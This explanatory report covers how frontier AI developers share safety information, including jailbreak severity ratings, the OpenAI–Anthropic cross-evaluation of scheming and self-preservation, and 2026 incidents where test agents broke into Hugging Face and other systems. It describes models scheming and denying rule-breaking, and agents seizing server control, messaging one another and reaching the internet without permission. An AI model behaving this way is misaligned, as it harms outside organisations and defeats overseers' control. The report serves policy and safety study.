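# Information Sharing and Common Risk Terms Among Frontier AI Developers

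## What would AI developers need to tell one another, and why do common terms matter?

Information sharing among frontier AI developers is the exchange of safety-relevant knowledge between the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer usually learns of a problem in its own model before outsiders do. Its staff may find that the model can help plan a cyberattack, that a certain kind of request gets past the safeguards, or that the model did something in a test that nobody had asked it to do. Other developers may have the same problem without knowing it. A warning helps them only if they receive it and understand its terms as the sender meant them.

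Which companies count as frontier developers depends on the criterion. Six belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the non-profit body through which they exchange risk information: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted twelve developers with a published safety framework, a policy on the capabilities a company tests for and what it does when a model has them. The twelve were those six and Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. The word "frontier" has no fixed meaning either. The FMF's founders, in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), reserved it for models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. The companies that signed commitments in Seoul a year later also included models that match the most advanced ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues,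 2026) uses the word for general-purpose systems broadly.

### Why the models share weaknesses

Frontier models all learn patterns from very large amounts of data, and their developers then add similar types of safeguards, such as refusal training, written instructions, classifiers that screen requests, and output filters. A jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block, may therefore work on several companies' products.

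In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models for security flaws, combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques, both with software and by hand, and ran 1,500 of the resulting attacks against each of four leading models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one risk area, such as chemical threats. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models' weaknesses therefore overlap only in part. Because the techniques were already public, a lack of warning cannot by itself explain the gap. More likely, xAI and Google lacked the defence or had not decided to install it.

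Developers also face some of the same attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts, lists state intrusion, model theft, insider infiltration and data poisoning (planting harmful material in training data) among the threats that developers share. Some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and, as they disclose, could profit from the recommendations. Ordinary misuse is also a shared problem, because someone refused by one model can try another.

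Several developers also hire the same outside testers. Irregular works for frontier laboratories and governments, and Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that FAR.AI, which he leads, examines unreleased models for many developers. Companies that rely on the same few testers benefit from those testers' experience but probably also share their blind spots. A tester may find a flaw in one company's model that it has already seen in another's, but confidentiality terms may prevent it from telling either company.

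### Five kinds of safety information

**Vulnerabilities and jailbreaks.** In 2026 Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, as Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* recounts. Other developers' safeguard teams can try such a method on their own models and close the gap if it works. Attackers can also use it as long as any company's model remains vulnerable, so the exact method is the riskiest part to publish.

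**Threat intelligence** is information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. For instance, North Korean operatives have used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get IT jobs at US companies, and Gekker and colleagues treat the scheme as a danger to AI laboratories. A description of the false applications would help recruiters and security staff at other companies, as well as the agencies that pursue the operatives. But if it became public, the operatives would learn which traces to remove. Governments also hold much intelligence of this kind and have their own sources to protect.

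Developers would need to share the results of dangerous-capability tests, which they run before release to see whether a model can, for example, find exploitable software flaws or guide work on biological weapons. If a new model scored far above its predecessor on the software test, other developers could look for the same jump in their own models and revise their safety frameworks, and government specialists could propose further tests. Publishing the results would have a commercial cost, since even a forecast of a model's capability level can give competitors insight into its performance and costs (Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*). It would also show malicious users which model to seek out.

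**Incidents and near misses.** An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused harm or met the stated criteria of a law or scheme. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If an AI agent under test tried to copy files to an outside server and a firewall stopped it, no harm would result, but every company with a similar test set-up would want to check its own firewall. Regulators would want to know how often such events happen. Public records have been a poor source of this information. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) described it, but it covered only tangible harms from deployed systems and left out near misses. Fuller reports could expose the company concerned to lawsuits, penalties and embarrassment, and could endanger others by describing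 a method an attacker could use.

**Safety methods** include training techniques, monitoring for misuse and customer screening. FAR.AI's results suggest that these methods may be the most useful thing to share, since Anthropic and OpenAI evidently had working defences against attacks that broke the models of two other companies, including Google, which belongs to the FMF with both of them. Safety methods may also be the hardest to share. Kolt and colleagues point out that a technique for alignment (making a model behave as intended) both reduces risk and improves the product, so a developer that shares it may strengthen a rival. A detailed account of monitoring can also show attackers what the monitoring misses.

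Most of the security harms on this list come from publication, and developers can avoid many of them by limiting who receives the information. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed that developers share information on risks, harms and mitigations with one another, governments and independent experts, but share details of training and deployment only with governments. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any from the others. Kolt and colleagues concede that the two categories overlap, and give alignment techniques as an example of information that fits both.

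### Sharing, reporting and response

Warning competitors, notifying a regulator, and stopping an incident under way are three different tasks for a company. In a May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) objected that people often use the three terms in the title interchangeably. It distinguished them as follows.

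| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
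| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and affected parties |

If a model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model) are stolen, the company's security staff cut off the intruder's access and work out what is missing, which is called response. If a law requires it, the company also notifies an authority, which is called reporting. It may then tell other developers how the intruder got in, which is called sharing. A voluntary briefing to a government about a new capability also counts as sharing, because no event has triggered it.

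Based on this distinction, the Frontier Model Forum wants legal duties to cover precisely defined events and most near misses to be left to voluntary channels. It argues that broad duties would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that companies will say less in a sharing forum if taking part can trigger a duty to report. Both arguments are plausible, and both suit the companies that would have to report. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. The distinction is valid whether one prefers narrow or broad legal duties.

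### One jailbreak and two companies

A hypothetical case shows what an information-sharing channel and common terms would each contribute. While testing its own model, Company A finds a jailbreak that gets the model to help with several kinds of cyberattack. It fixes its safeguards within a week. The jailbreak also works on Company B's model, but nobody at either company knows this.

If the two developers have no channel for sharing findings, B's model stays vulnerable at least until B's own testers, an outside researcher or an attacker finds the same method. Gekker and colleagues write that failures found by one organisation "often remain unknown to others until they recur", though they give no count.

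Now suppose the companies have a secure channel but no agreed terms for severity. A sends B a jailbreak and rates it "high", which A uses for any method that works across many kinds of request, while B reserves "high" for methods that give an attacker help existing tools could not. B's staff try the jailbreak on a single task, get an answer that any search engine would have supplied, rate it "low" and schedule the fix for an update two months away. B's model remains vulnerable even though both companies followed their own rules.

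With a channel and a common scale, A can send B separate scores for the things that "high" had combined. A gives the jailbreak 3 out of 3 for scope, since it works on unrelated kinds of attack, and 1 out of 3 for capability gain, since A's model offers little beyond existing tools. B's staff now know to test the jailbreak on several tasks instead of one. They find that B's stronger model gives more dangerous help than A's did, so they score the capability gain at 2 and bring the repair forward, though the scale doesn't oblige them to. The companies' scores still differ, but each company can see where.

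The scores in the example follow a real proposal that grew out of Amazon's finding about Fable 5. The US government responded to that finding with export restrictions, and users lost access to the model for about three weeks. But less capable models could find the same software flaws, Techzine reported, and Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that there was no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity, and that one would let developers and governments discuss the risk in consistent terms. It was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on four scores: capability gain, breadth of that gain, ease of weaponization and discoverability (Quartz, 2026).

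Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale that would rank this jailbreak low. But people who report flaws to the companies make the same complaint. Gleave finds that developers listen to them, then dispute how severe the flaws are and decide for themselves when to fix them. The FMF has since published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework with four scores from 0 to 3. The FMF is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the system in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

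Companies differ in how they define severity and also in their capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that developers have usually described their safeguards by comparing a model with its own predecessor, which doesn't show how it compares with a competitor's. Cybersecurity has gone further with standardisation. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how organisations in that field use STIX, a standard machine-readable language for threats, and TAXII, a set of rules for transmitting them, so that one organisation's software can read another's warning. Gekker and colleagues call a taxonomy of AI security incidents a prerequisite for nearly all other work on sharing. They also caution against standardising too early, because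 some disputes over terms reflect disagreements about substance that a glossary will not settle.

### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) reported. In the second commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards. They also agreed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices. The forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information on new capabilities and threats, but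 the companies did not promise that it would.

Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the FMF. They said it would "establish trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information among companies, governments and relevant stakeholders" and follow the cybersecurity industry's practice on responsible disclosure. On common standards, they spoke of identifying best practices and building a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks.

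Sixteen organisations made the next promise at the AI summit in Seoul, where they signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published on May 21. Others joined later. In the copy kept by AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, the passage on sharing consists of the words "to work toward information sharing", without specifying what would be shared or with whom. Under paragraph V, the signatories will "contribute to and take into account" emerging best practice and international standards on identifying, assessing and mitigating risk. Under paragraph VII, they should give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details that they cannot make public. Each company was to set its own risk thresholds, with input from such actors. The UK government announced that 27 nations had agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds,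 but that promise was made by governments rather than companies.

None of these texts calls for the companies to tell one another about incidents or near misses, and none contains a common scale of severity. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France, but no text sets a deadline for sharing information. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later scored the companies on public evidence. They found much of the 2023 wording vague and noted that nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance. In March 2025, twenty months after the first promise, the FMF's members signed a specific agreement to share risk information.

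## What do developers share with one another now?

Most of what the public knows about private sharing between frontier developers concerns one channel, which the FMF runs for its six members under the March 2025 agreement. Two of those members, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also tested each other's models. Developers also publish a good deal about attackers, which their competitors can read. Google and Anthropic both issue reports on how criminals and state-linked groups use AI. Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, relied on those reports when he told a US House subcommittee that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents to scout targets, break in and remove data (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

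### The agreement among the FMF's members

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed an information-sharing agreement, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on March 28, 2025. The FMF had spent the previous year working with the companies' technical experts and lawyers to determine what the companies could share and what legal protection they would need. It also tried out briefings on material that members had published, including several jailbreaks from Anthropic and OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, and helped to notify researchers at the other companies. Companies gave up little by sending these notices, because the material was already public. The agreement went further by covering information that a company would otherwise keep to itself.

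The FMF calls the agreement voluntary and says it "enables" signatories to share. The FMF's public descriptions include no requirement to report anything, so a member could apparently sign and share nothing. Anything a member does share must fall into one of three categories, which the FMF defines as follows.

| Category | What it covers | The FMF's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Flaws that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functioning | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning |
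| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them | Possible attackers, attack routes, technical traces of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, model autonomy |

These categories cover vulnerabilities, threat intelligence and the results of dangerous-capability tests, but there is no separate category for incidents and near misses. If an agent escaped its test environment, the developer could report the flaw the agent used or the autonomy it showed, but someone at the company would first have to decide that the event fit one of the existing categories. The gap is odd because the FMF argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better than legal reporting duties do. Safety methods have no category either,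 though members seem to share some anyway.

The FMF deliberately kept the scope narrow. It reasons that a short list of serious risks brings together the teams that work on them, and that a broader exchange would overwhelm those teams with material they could not use. Meserole made the same case to the subcommittee, asking for channels that favour useful information over volume. As a result, many of the harms people already complain of, such as biased decisions or a chatbot's effect on a distressed user, presumably fall outside the agreement unless they also point to one of the large-scale dangers.

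The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The FMF lists nine permitted uses. Five concern the recipient's own defences: detecting threats, strengthening safeguards, monitoring for misuse, finding vulnerabilities in its systems, and planning for incidents. The other four are safety evaluations, safety research, internal policies and compliance procedures, and safety-specific work on the model, which can include generating artificial training data to close a known safety gap.

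Suppose Company A tells Company B that A's unreleased model is far better than its predecessor at finding exploitable software flaws. These rules allow B to respond by adding harder cyber tests for its own next model and tightening its filters, but not by bringing forward a launch or changing a price. The restriction protects A's commercial secrets and partly addresses the antitrust concern that companies exchanging such information might stop competing. The FMF says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure antitrust compliance, but it has not publicly explained how they work.

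Limits on use are harder to apply to knowledge than to documents. B's staff can lock away A's file, but they cannot forget that A's next model is much more capable, and an outsider would struggle to show that this knowledge had influenced a product decision. The safety work permitted on models also overlaps with product improvement, as Kolt and colleagues described, because a developer that trains its model on a competitor's jailbreaks also improves its competing product.

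### What the members report after the first year

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in the covered categories. It mentioned security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols", and said that these had supported the companies' efforts to make their models safer. A jailbreak repository is a collection of working attacks, which another developer can run against its own model to see which ones succeed.

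The FMF also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose depending on who makes them. For example, a student and someone planning an attack may ask the same question about how a virus infects human cells. The resources are documents on emerging practice for what a model should answer and datasets for evaluating the answers. If the members follow the same practice, people will find it harder to get an answer from one model after another has refused. The FMF said in February that it hoped to say more about these resources later in the year.

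By May the FMF was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no example of a specific flaw that one company had reported and another had then repaired. There are sound reasons to withhold the technical content of a warning, and a company that has just fixed a dangerous flaw may not want its name attached to it. But the FMF has also not published the following, most of which it could give as totals without describing a single attack:

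- how many warnings the members have sent, and whether all six have sent any;
- how long a company takes to pass on a finding, and how long recipients take to act on it;
- how often a member has declined to share something that fell within the scope, or declined to answer a question from another member;
- what happens to a company that uses information for a purpose outside the nine, and whether this has ever happened.

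The number of warnings shared would be a poor measure of how useful the exchange is, because one short message about a new method of attack could matter more than a repository of 5,000 variants of a single trick. Better measures would be the time between discovery and warning, and the share of warnings that led a recipient to find the same flaw in its own model. If most recipients found that they were already protected, the exchange would be of little use, however many warnings they received.

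FAR.AI's tests of July 2026 give some indirect outside evidence. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had by then belonged to the agreement for more than a year, yet of the three only Google's model had universal jailbreaks. The agreement evidently did not bring their defences to a similar level. Anthropic and OpenAI may not have shared the methods that protected them, or they may have shared them and Google had not applied them to that model. Both are possible because the agreement has no category for safety methods and, as far as outsiders can tell, does not require members to act on what they receive.

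Membership also limits sharing. xAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in the same test, does not belong to the FMF, and neither does any Chinese developer. In February the FMF announced plans to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, and in May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement. Sharing with governments, part of the FMF's founding mandate, was still something to explore.

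Meserole told the subcommittee that many frontier developers also have their own voluntary channels with the US government, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that works with companies on testing AI models. He advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of building new ones, because trusted relationships take time to form. He may well be right, but he would be expected to favor existing channels because he runs one. Some of his organization's members seem to want something more. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a standards body modelled on the US brokerage industry's self-regulator (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

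### Sharing to stop competitors from copying models

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 6, 2026) reported that the three companies were also using the FMF's channel to exchange information for detecting adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model against the owner's terms. Distillation itself is ordinary practice. A company may distil its large model into a smaller and cheaper one, or allow customers to do so for products that do not compete with its own. The US companies accuse other developers, mainly Chinese ones, of copying their models without permission.

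The story relied on people familiar with the exchange, but OpenAI also confirmed on the record that it took part, according to the text published in the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI pointed to a memo in which it had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of US laboratories. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment. One anonymous source said US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs the American companies billions of dollars a year in profit. Nobody has published the calculation behind that estimate, which would require an assumption about how many customers would have paid for the original.

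The companies have not described what they exchange, but they have a clear reason to share information about attempts to copy their models. Someone who wants to copy a model needs a very large number of its answers and can spread the requests over many accounts, and perhaps over several companies' models. Each company sees only the requests to its own service. If OpenAI closes a group of accounts and shares the payment details, network addresses or typical wording that identified them, Google can search for the same signs. Cybersecurity companies have long exchanged such information for the same reason.

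This exchange has a safety rationale as well as a commercial one. In Meserole's account, distillation transfers a model's capabilities to the copy but not its safeguards. If the copier releases the new model openly, anyone can use those capabilities without filters or monitoring. The exchange could therefore plausibly fall under the FMF's category of threats, and blocking a copier could count as a permitted security purpose even though it also protects sales.

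Judging by their incentives, developers probably share information that protects revenue more readily than news of their own failures. A company that reports an attempt to copy its model presents itself as the victim, and it benefits when the recipient acts on the warning. If OpenAI warns Google and Google blocks the copier, that weakens a low-priced competitor that would have taken customers from both. A company that reports a jailbreak admits a flaw in its own product and helps a competitor improve theirs. Reporting that its own agent broke the rules in a test is an even bigger admission, and the other developers may have no similar problem to fix.

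The public record is too thin to confirm this. The FMF reported exchanges of jailbreaks two months before the distillation story appeared, and sharing a jailbreak at least partly reveals a developer's own failure. The distillation exchange is also better known for reasons unrelated to its size. Reporters found sources willing to discuss it, and OpenAI, which was lobbying Congress about DeepSeek, had a reason to confirm it. The common interest also did not remove every obstacle, since Meserole asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export-control law and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

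The FMF's public accounts describe no case in which one member told the others that its own model had misbehaved. The obvious place to look for one is the series of 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used their in-house tests to look for problems in each other's publicly released models. This was a different kind of sharing, since neither company had to decide which of its own findings to send. They published the results in parallel on August 27. OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as the first of its kind.

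The testers worked through an API, which lets software send requests to a model, and the companies relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model, such as filters on requests. The filters would have stopped many test questions from reaching the model. Relaxing these safeguards shows how the model itself behaves, but the results do not describe what an ordinary user would have encountered. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's side of the work.

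| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| The other company's models | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| What the testers looked for | Obedience to the right instruction when two conflict, resistance to jailbreaks, false answers, scheming | Flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, ability to undermine tests and oversight |
| Some main findings | Claude handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. It declined up to 70% of questions in tests for false answers | o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as Claude or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were readier to help with misuse |

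Scheming here means that a model lies, deliberately underperforms or pursues a goal of its own against its instructions. OpenAI tested for it with 13 scenarios built by Apollo Research, an organisation that specialises in such tests. Each scenario put the model in a high-stakes situation with conflicting goals. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, the average rate of scheming stayed below 25% across the models, and reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, had both the highest and the lowest rates. These rates depend heavily on the scenarios. Testers choose situations that tempt a model to misbehave, so a 25% rate in the test does not mean that a model schemes in a quarter of its ordinary work.

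The exercise did not rank the two companies, and it could not easily have done so. OpenAI cautioned that the companies were not aiming for exact comparisons, because each knew its own models far better and had different access to them. The two sets of tests also measured different things. Press accounts gave different findings, which can all be true at once. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's tests that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4. A year later, according to a summary in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, and OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm.

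Whether the 70% figure counts as a good result depends on how the test is scored. OpenAI read it as a sign that the Claude models could detect their own uncertainty, but also as a limit on their usefulness, and found that o3 and o4-mini declined less often and gave more false answers. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. The first declines 70 and gets 15 of the remaining 30 wrong. The second declines 10 and gets 45 of the remaining 90 wrong. Both are wrong half the time when they answer, but the second gives three times as many false answers and three times as many correct ones. Whether the first model is safer depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer, and a developer that sets the scoring rule for its own tests decides that in advance. Two companies that wanted comparable figures would have to agree on the rule as well as the questions.

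Even so, the exercise had an outside team with different habits and tests examine each company's models and publish its findings, including those that favoured the other company. The FMF's summaries do not document anything similar. Anthropic found no general advantage for its own models over o3 and o4-mini, which makes its account more believable than a favourable comparison would have been. Anthropic also gave a reason to repeat such work, since designing these scenarios involves so many choices that "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone".

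The timing was less good, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the reports came out. OpenAI said the new model had improved substantially on flattery and false answers, so readers learned about weaknesses in models that it had already begun to replace. That delay does little harm when the aim is to improve testing methods. But a joint publication weeks or months after the tests would be too slow to warn another company about a dangerous flaw, and the companies would need to tell each other at once. Both companies also tested only released models, so anything dangerous in them was already available to users.

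### The proposed testing agreement

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed testing each other's models again, this time under a binding contract. The Information first reported the talks on September 21 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Under the proposed terms, each company would get API access to the other's commercially available models, look for vulnerabilities and hidden risks, and keep none of the other's data. The last condition presumably addresses concerns about distillation, because a tester with extensive access to a model could also collect its answers to train another model.

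News organisations then gave different accounts of whether the talks were still going on. Mint described a negotiation in progress. Rai (2026) did too, in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, and added that nobody had presented the pact as complete. The South Korean broadcaster SBS, in *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, put the talks earlier in the year. SBS also gave a fuller account of the original story, in which a person who knew of the discussions said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the agreement before OpenAI's unreleased agents broke into outside systems in July. Both companies declined to comment.

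In a third account, the companies reached the contract stage but abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) takes this second-hand from a podcast's summary of the reporting, and the explanations it offers, such as legal liability and the exposure of trade secrets, are Ehsan's own. The word "neared" in The Information's headline fits the Korean account best. The companies probably came close to an agreement in the first half of 2026 and either did not sign it or signed it without saying so. Neither has announced one since.

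The agreement covered only commercial models, so it would in any case have left out the models that caused most concern in 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Elon Musk proposed a broader arrangement at a conference on September 15, in which competing laboratories would review one another's models before release. That would catch problems earlier, but it would also show a competitor the product before customers saw it.

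OpenAI and Anthropic have since put more effort into working with outside evaluators than with each other. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has signed agreements that will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal resources such as unfinished models, source code and training data. An API provides much less access. Apollo Research will examine whether certain models could covertly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The company being evaluated receives the findings first, and its competitors see them only if the evaluator is allowed to publish them.

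How much evaluators may publish is still in dispute. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

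To keep proprietary information from reaching competitors, the companies and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The concern is that a person cannot easily separate what they know about a competitor's safeguards from what they know about its methods. However, the rule would leave fewer people able to notice a flaw that two laboratories have in common. An evaluator's organisation could still compare findings from its separate teams, but only if the contracts allowed it.

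### What independent scores can measure

Two groups of outside researchers have tried to grade the companies. In an August 2025 study, Wang and colleagues used a detailed scoring guide to assess public evidence that sixteen companies had kept the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Information sharing was one of the eight commitments, so a company could score well overall and still do poorly on it.

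*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published that December by Stelling, Murray and colleagues of the non-profit SaferAI, graded the written safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. One criterion concerns sharing with industry peers and government bodies. The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. These low scores are compatible with OpenAI's 83% in the earlier study because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues looked for signs that companies had kept their 2023 promises, much of whose wording was easy to satisfy, while SaferAI's researchers assessed whether companies' policies commit them to practices that are normal in other dangerous industries.

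Neither method can detect a private exchange. If one FMF member sent the others a serious warning every month but published nothing about it, and another member had never sent anything, the public evidence for both would be the same announcement that all six members signed the agreement. A scoring guide that accepts membership as proof of sharing would credit both companies, while a stricter guide that requires proof of actual exchanges would credit neither. A company could also improve its score by describing its participation at greater length in its safety framework, without sending any more warnings.

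The scores are therefore better evidence of openness towards the public than of sharing between companies. A low mark on sharing may mean that a company keeps its findings to itself or that it shares them through a confidential channel. The FMF could reduce that uncertainty by publishing how many members had sent warnings and how quickly, while keeping the warnings private.

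## Who told whom when AI agents entered outside systems in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the computer systems of outside organisations during security tests. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself. The tests measured how well the models could attack a network, and the developers had not meant the models to break into real organisations. Unlike the FMF's private warnings, these incidents left dated records that show who passed on the news and how long it took. An empty cell below means the date is unknown.

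| Event | When it happened | Developer learned | Victim told | Government told | Public told | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 (knew of the break-in already) | | July 21 | 7 days to discovery, 1 more to the public |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 27 (two of three reached) | | July 30 | About 3 months to discovery for the earliest; then 3 days to the victims, 6 to the public |
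| OpenAI model enters a website during a test by Irregular | | July 29 | By August 4 | | August 4 | 6 days from discovery to the public |
| Models from OpenAI and another developer exceed the limits of a UK government test | From July 25 | August 3 (OpenAI) | | July 28 (found by the government's own testers) | August 4 | 6 days from the testers' discovery to OpenAI, 1 more to the public |
| Meta model enters a company | | | | | August 5 | |
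| Google model enters three companies | May | Late July | July | Told, no date given | September 18 | 2 to 3 months to discovery, about 7 weeks more to the public |
| Agent incident at the Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | | | September 10 | | 84 days from event to government |

The two Medicare dates are unconfirmed. If they are right, 84 days is the longest known wait before a government heard of one of these events. The dates do not show whether the developer noticed the event late or reported it late. The column for governments has few entries. Google said it had informed federal authorities as well as the three companies, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Anthropic's public account mentions no notice to any government.

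### How OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets, announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. It did not yet know that OpenAI was responsible, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI did not know either. Its agents had entered Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws.

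OpenAI's August 26 technical report describes how the two companies worked out that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool detected odd activity inside OpenAI's research network. On July 20 OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the break-in, and its investigators had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the same moment from an August talk in which OpenAI described learning that it was the attacker by trying to help the victim.

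Each company therefore held evidence that meant little without the other's. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the server name. If Hugging Face had it by July 17, the companies could have made the connection three days sooner by exchanging technical traces in that first conversation. The break-in was over by then, but the tests were still running, and on July 19 agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

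Hugging Face tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work, The Record reported. Once the two companies were in touch, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access.

### What the August 26 reports added

OpenAI told the public only one day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, but its technical report shows that some staff had seen related behaviour nearly two months earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages on an internal server and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced a monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop it. On July 5, after the server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI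 resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also quotes.

On July 6, a day after finding the compromised server, OpenAI reported the flaw in the server's software to its maker, JFrog. Security staff have long had a customary way to report software flaws to the maker, but a report about the agents' behaviour had no obvious recipient. Other developers were running similar tests and could have used a warning that agents had started to cooperate without permission and look for a way out, but OpenAI's account of those weeks mentions no such warning.

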